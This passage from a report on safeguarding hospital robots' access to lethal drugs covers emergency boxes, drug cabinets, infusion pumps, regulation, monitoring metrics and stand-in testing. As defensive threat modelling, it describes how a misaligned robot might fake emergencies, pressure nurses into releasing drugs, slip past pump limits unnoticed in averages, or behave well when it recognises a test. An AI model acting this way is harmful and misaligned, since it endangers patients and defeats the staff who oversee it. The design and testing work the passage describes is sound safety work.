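The robot is the slowest option, but the nurse can start resuscitation while it travels. Using the sealed box is much faster than waiting for the robot or going to the cabinet, and it does not depend on the network. The box's contents may matter even more than its distance. In the simulated emergency that Kuitunen and colleagues reviewed, ready-filled syringes saved two minutes of preparation, which is more than the time a nurse saves by going to the box instead of the cabinet.

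If a robot can request the time-limited release, a misaligned robot could report a false emergency and rely on a tired nurse to approve the request. The nurse should instead have to start the process, after seeing the patient, on a device the robot can't operate.

A doctor could authorise a release by video if no nurse was free. This would help small facilities at night, but an attacker might fake the doctor's command. The cabinet would therefore need proof of the doctor's identity that did not pass through the robot or its server.

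Deception over a network can't open a sealed box, but the box puts lethal drugs close to patients, and its seal reveals a theft only after it has happened. A robot with an arm could break the seal, so the box should be behind a door or latch that the robot can't open. Staff can also misuse the box, as Wettlaufer did with uncounted drugs, so someone should check the seal at every shift change, and opening the box should set off an alarm.

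Care homes have a harder problem, because they may have nobody on duty at night who is trained to inject a drug. In that case, a box of injectable drugs would add danger without helping anyone. Such a home should stock only the drugs its night staff can give, and call an ambulance when a patient needs anything else. A robot with no access to drugs can still call for help, unlock the front door for the ambulance crew and light the way to the patient's room.

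## Who sets the limits, and how can a facility tell whether they work?

Several organisations set the limits on a hospital's equipment, but none is responsible for how a robot might use it. The maker decides what a pump can do, a hospital committee sets the pump's dose limits, and regulators mostly review one device at a time. If a robot from one company operates a pump from another, quite possibly nobody has checked the two together. Apart from rules on controlled drugs, the main American, European and international rules leave the hospital to decide which lethal items a robot may reach. The hospital also has to test whether its limits work, because the usual statistics can look good while a limit is failing.

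### Who decides at present

A pump's maker decides how fast it can run, whether it accepts commands over a network and whether a user can leave the drug library. The hospital sets the dose limits within those bounds. *Smart pumps, smart management, safe patients* (Berndt and Steinheiser, 2021) recommends an oversight committee that includes pharmacists, nurses, prescribers, risk managers, engineers and IT staff. The committee should meet regularly to review overrides, averted errors, infusions run without the library, reported mistakes and recalls.

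This committee is well placed to set a robot's limits because it already knows which drugs are dangerous and where the pumps' limits fail. But nobody on the recommended list is responsible for robots. A hospital's supplies department could buy a delivery robot as ordinary equipment, and the committee might not hear of it until it arrived on a ward carrying insulin.

It can also be unclear who is in charge of a robot while it works. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review, predicts that the nurses who hand over instruments will supervise robotic assistants and the nurses who fetch supplies will coordinate delivery robots. It also says that AI could cause confusion about who leads the team. A nurse who supervises a robot should be able to stop it but not to widen its permissions, because there is little time during an operation to question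 a request that the robot may have prompted.

### When one company's robot uses another company's pump

Suppose a hospital buys a general-purpose humanoid robot and has it press the buttons on an infusion pump. The pump's maker designed the buttons for trained clinicians. The robot's maker tested the arm, but not with this pump. A third company trained the AI model and may have tested it mainly on text. Each company could have done its job well without anyone asking what happens if the model directs the robot to enter a dangerous dose.

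Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a model's risks can change once it has a body, because a mistake or a successful attack can then cause physical harm. They conclude that managing these risks requires several companies in the supply chain to work together. This is a position paper that discusses robots only briefly, but the humanoid and the pump are a clear example of the problem.

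American device law can leave a robot's use of a medical device unreviewed. To sell a new infusion pump, the maker normally has to show the FDA that it is as safe and effective as a similar pump already on the market. Whether the FDA reviews a robot depends on what its maker intends it for, and a robot sold to carry supplies is generally not a medical device. If a hospital later has that robot press a pump's buttons, neither maker has asked the FDA to review that use. The FDA mainly regulates manufacturers, not how hospitals use the equipment they own.

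Regulators can review a connection between two companies' products when asked. In 2019 the FDA created a category for pumps built to take commands from another company's dosing software, starting with an insulin pump. The pump's maker has to show that the connection is secure and that treatment stays safe if the connection is lost. This is a useful model for hospital pumps, but it assumes an electronic connection, and a pump can't detect whether a nurse or a robot is pressing its buttons.

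Updates widen the gap. The medical news and reference service epocrates notes that regulators authorise AI devices as they exist at the time. American law reduces this problem for medical devices by letting makers agree some planned changes with the FDA in advance. A robot that isn't a medical device can receive a new AI model overnight without that review, and the hospital's own tests of the old model may then be a poor guide to how the robot will behave.

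### What the rules cover in December 2026

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Do they limit which dangerous items a robot can reach? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | In force | No. The FDA reviews each device for its intended use |
| US controlled-drug rules | In force | Yes, but only for drugs that people misuse |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Partly. A robot must keep to the task and space its maker defines |
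| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not directly. They cover how makers manage an AI system's risks |
| ISO 13482 for service robots | 2014 edition, with a replacement in final draft in June 2026 | No. It covers collisions, force, movement and software security |

The American rules on controlled drugs are the only ones in the table written to keep people away from particular drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration has long required hospitals and pharmacies to guard these drugs against theft, keep records and report losses. A pharmacy that installs a dispensing cabinet in a care home has to register at that address. A hospital still has all its duties under these rules when it lets a robot carry opioids. But the rules don't cover insulin or concentrated potassium.

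*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes closer to limiting what the robot itself does. It covers machines such as delivery robots and humanoids. Makers of autonomous machines that can learn must design the controls so that the machine does not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". How much this protects patients depends on how narrowly the maker defines the task. If the task is to carry objects of up to 5 kilograms around a building, a robot that picks up a syringe of opioid stays within its defined task. A hospital would want the definition to name the rooms the robot may enter and the kinds of item it may carry.

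Several other requirements would help keep limits out of a robot's control. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks, and the machine must record changes to its software.

A maker could still meet many of these requirements without considering a misaligned robot. The regulation defines foreseeable misuse as resulting from "readily predictable human behaviour". For machines that learn, the maker must assess the hazards of their intended evolution, but a harmful goal would be unintended. However, the regulation also requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations, and a regulator could read this broadly enough to cover a harmful goal.

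The rules on records are also of limited use to hospitals. Machines with software-based safety systems must keep data on safety decisions for a year, but only so that the maker can prove compliance if a national authority asks. A hospital that wants to see these records after an incident should write that access into its contract with the maker.

According to a European Parliament summary, an independent assessor must examine a machine before it goes on sale if machine learning performs a safety function, such as deciding when to brake for a person. If a robot's AI only chooses its errands and conventional sensors control the brakes, the maker may not need an outside assessment. Keeping AI out of the brakes is good design, but then no outsider might examine how the AI chooses errands, and a misaligned robot would do much of its harm through those choices.

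The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including on human oversight and cybersecurity, but they do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

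Under the amendments, most of the high-risk rules will also not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation in time for 2 August 2028, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains. A surgical robot is a medical device and a delivery robot is usually machinery, so two robots in the same operating room could fall under different rules. Older models may be exempt from the new rules for some time. Cooley explains that a high-risk system lawfully on sale before its deadline can stay on sale as long as its design does not materially change.

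The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for service robots, ISO 13482. The final draft of the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is not intended for medical applications. The 2024 draft has sections on collisions, force, speed, operating space, unauthorised use and cyber security, but none on dangerous items a robot might pick up. It also tells designers to consider whether some of the reference data suit elderly people and children, which matters a great deal in a care home. A hospital should not treat a certificate under this standard as evidence that a robot is safe around drugs.

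### Guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, issued in April 2021, urges hospitals to use the dose limits in their smart pumps' drug libraries. In one example, a worker on a busy floor uses a pump without its library, enters the wrong flow rate, and seriously injures a patient. The alert also cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the pump or its library made up about 10 percent of the errors and policy violations in giving infusions. It supports using the library, but it is about tired and distracted people and offers no advice on robots.

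ISMP recommends using the library for at least 95 percent of intravenous drugs, according to Berndt and Steinheiser. The institutions that Souza and colleagues studied averaged 96 percent, while the hospital in Bogotá reached 66 percent. The target allows exceptions for emergencies and for drugs that the library lacks. A robot should never need these exceptions, so any infusion it starts outside the library is a failure, even if the hospital as a whole meets the target.

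Governments have started to give advice on AI agents too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both recommend least privilege. The emerging advice is that developers should tie an agent's permissions to its current task. The organisation that deploys the agent, here the hospital, should adapt those permissions to its setting, require fresh authorisation for anything outside them, and prevent the agent from having excessive access to the computer it runs on. On a ward, a robot's permission to carry one bag to one room would end when the nurse took the bag. The advice is not binding and mostly concerns software, but it correctly gives the hospital part of the job, because a robot's maker can't know which cupboard on a particular ward holds the potassium.

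Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026) propose introducing humanoid robots into operating rooms in stages. According to a summary by CTSNet, a website for heart and chest surgeons, the robots would first be tested outside the clinic, then do low-risk work such as cleaning and sterilisation, and later assist during operations. Humanoid.guide's *Framework puts humanoid operating room robots in support roles* adds that early tasks could include stocking supplies. Robots would take on selected nursing tasks only after validation, and the early stages exclude high-risk surgical actions. Kernbach and colleagues acknowledge that wheeled or single-purpose robots may be safer and cheaper for some jobs, at least at first.

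Starting robots on easy tasks helps protect against accidents, since a dropped mop does less harm than a dropped scalpel. It protects less well against a robot that tries to cause harm, because an easy task can still give it access to dangerous drugs or devices. A robot that restocks an operating room might handle paralysing drugs alone, whereas one that holds a camera during surgery works in front of a whole team. Hospitals that adopt a staged plan should therefore grade each stage by what the robot can reach as well as by how hard the task is. Good behaviour in an early stage is also weak evidence of good behaviour in a later one if the robot had no access to drugs and so no chance to misuse them.

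### Numbers worth watching

A hospital can count how often a cabinet, gateway or pump blocks a robot. A count of zero is hard to interpret, because the robot may never have tried anything forbidden, the block may be broken, or the log may have missed the attempts. Staff can test the block and the log by making forbidden requests from the robot's account at random times and checking how many the system blocks and records. If it does so for all 20 requests in a month, the hospital knows that the block and the log are working, though they could still be missing up to 14 percent of such requests (at 95 percent confidence).

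**Overrides** need separate counts for robots and people. A robot should have none, so even one is a reason to investigate. People's overrides can hide a robot's influence. Suppose a cabinet blocks a robot's requests 30 times in a month, and in 25 of those cases a nurse takes out the same drug for the same patient within ten minutes. The robot's record shows 30 successful blocks, but the cabinet withheld only five items. Some of the 25 withdrawals were probably proper, and a pharmacist can find out which by comparing the robot's record with the nurses'. The comparison fails if nurses use each other's log-ins, as many did at the Finnish hospital.

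The share of **infusions run without limits** can stay low even when one robot runs all of its infusions that way. Suppose a hospital gives 100,000 infusions a year and uses the library for 96 percent of them. If a robot took over 500 of those library infusions and ran them in basic mode, library use would fall only to 95.5 percent, still above ISMP's target. Using the library also doesn't guarantee a hard limit. In the Cincinnati library for newborns, only 60 percent of entries had a hard maximum. If the same share of this hospital's library infusions had one, that would be only about 58 percent of all its infusions (0.96 × 0.60). A better measure is the share of infusions of the most dangerous drugs that run under a hard limit, counted separately for each robot.

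A hospital should also measure the **time it takes to get an emergency drug**, because tighter limits can improve the other figures while lengthening this wait. A cabinet's log starts when someone logs in, so it leaves out the walk to the cabinet and any time spent looking for a colleague. Drills give a better figure if someone times them from the call for help until the drug reaches the bed. However, an average can hide a slow response. If 19 drills take one minute each and the twentieth takes ten, the average is 87 seconds, which looks acceptable, but a real patient might have died in the twentieth. The hospital should report the slowest times and hold some drills at night.

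### Testing with harmless stand-ins

The most direct test is to tell a robot to do something forbidden when nobody can get hurt. A hospital could run it as follows:

1. Choose a forbidden action, such as taking an opioid from a drawer or starting a pump above its hard limit.
2. Clear the area of patients and real drugs. Put in marked containers of water, and run the pump's tubing into a jug.
3. Give one person a stop button and no other job.
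4. Tell the robot to carry out the action, and record how far it gets.
5. Have an engineer try the same action by controlling the robot's arm or using its account directly, without the AI model.
6. Count every stand-in out of the room.

The fifth step is the most important because the AI is not in control, so its behaviour can't affect the result. At step four, the AI may refuse, which leaves the lock untested. It may also behave well because it recognises a test, especially if the containers carry obvious marks. The marks still need to stay, since a convincing fake vial left on a ward could end up in a patient.

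Locks also need fewer repeated tests than AI models do, because if an account has no permission to release opioids, the cabinet should block every attempt until somebody changes the account. Testers should therefore spend their time trying every route, and repeat the tests whenever someone changes the robot's software, the cabinet's settings or the pump's drug library. At five minutes a test, one full round covering 20 forbidden actions on three robots takes five hours.

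The Machinery Regulation will help European hospitals test some of these limits. Where it applies, makers must design machines so that users can test the safety functions, and must supply any special equipment needed. This would cover the robot's own stop button or speed limit, but not the hospital's drug cabinet or another company's pump.

Testers can only try the ways around the limits that they think of. On psychiatric wards, patients pointed out hazards that staff had missed, so the testers should include people who did not design the limits, such as a night nurse or a porter. The tests should also include the robot asking a nurse to open a drawer that it can't open itself. Nurses who know that a request is a test will probably refuse more often. The hospital could get their agreement in advance to occasional unannounced tests, and promise not to discipline anyone who opens the drawer.
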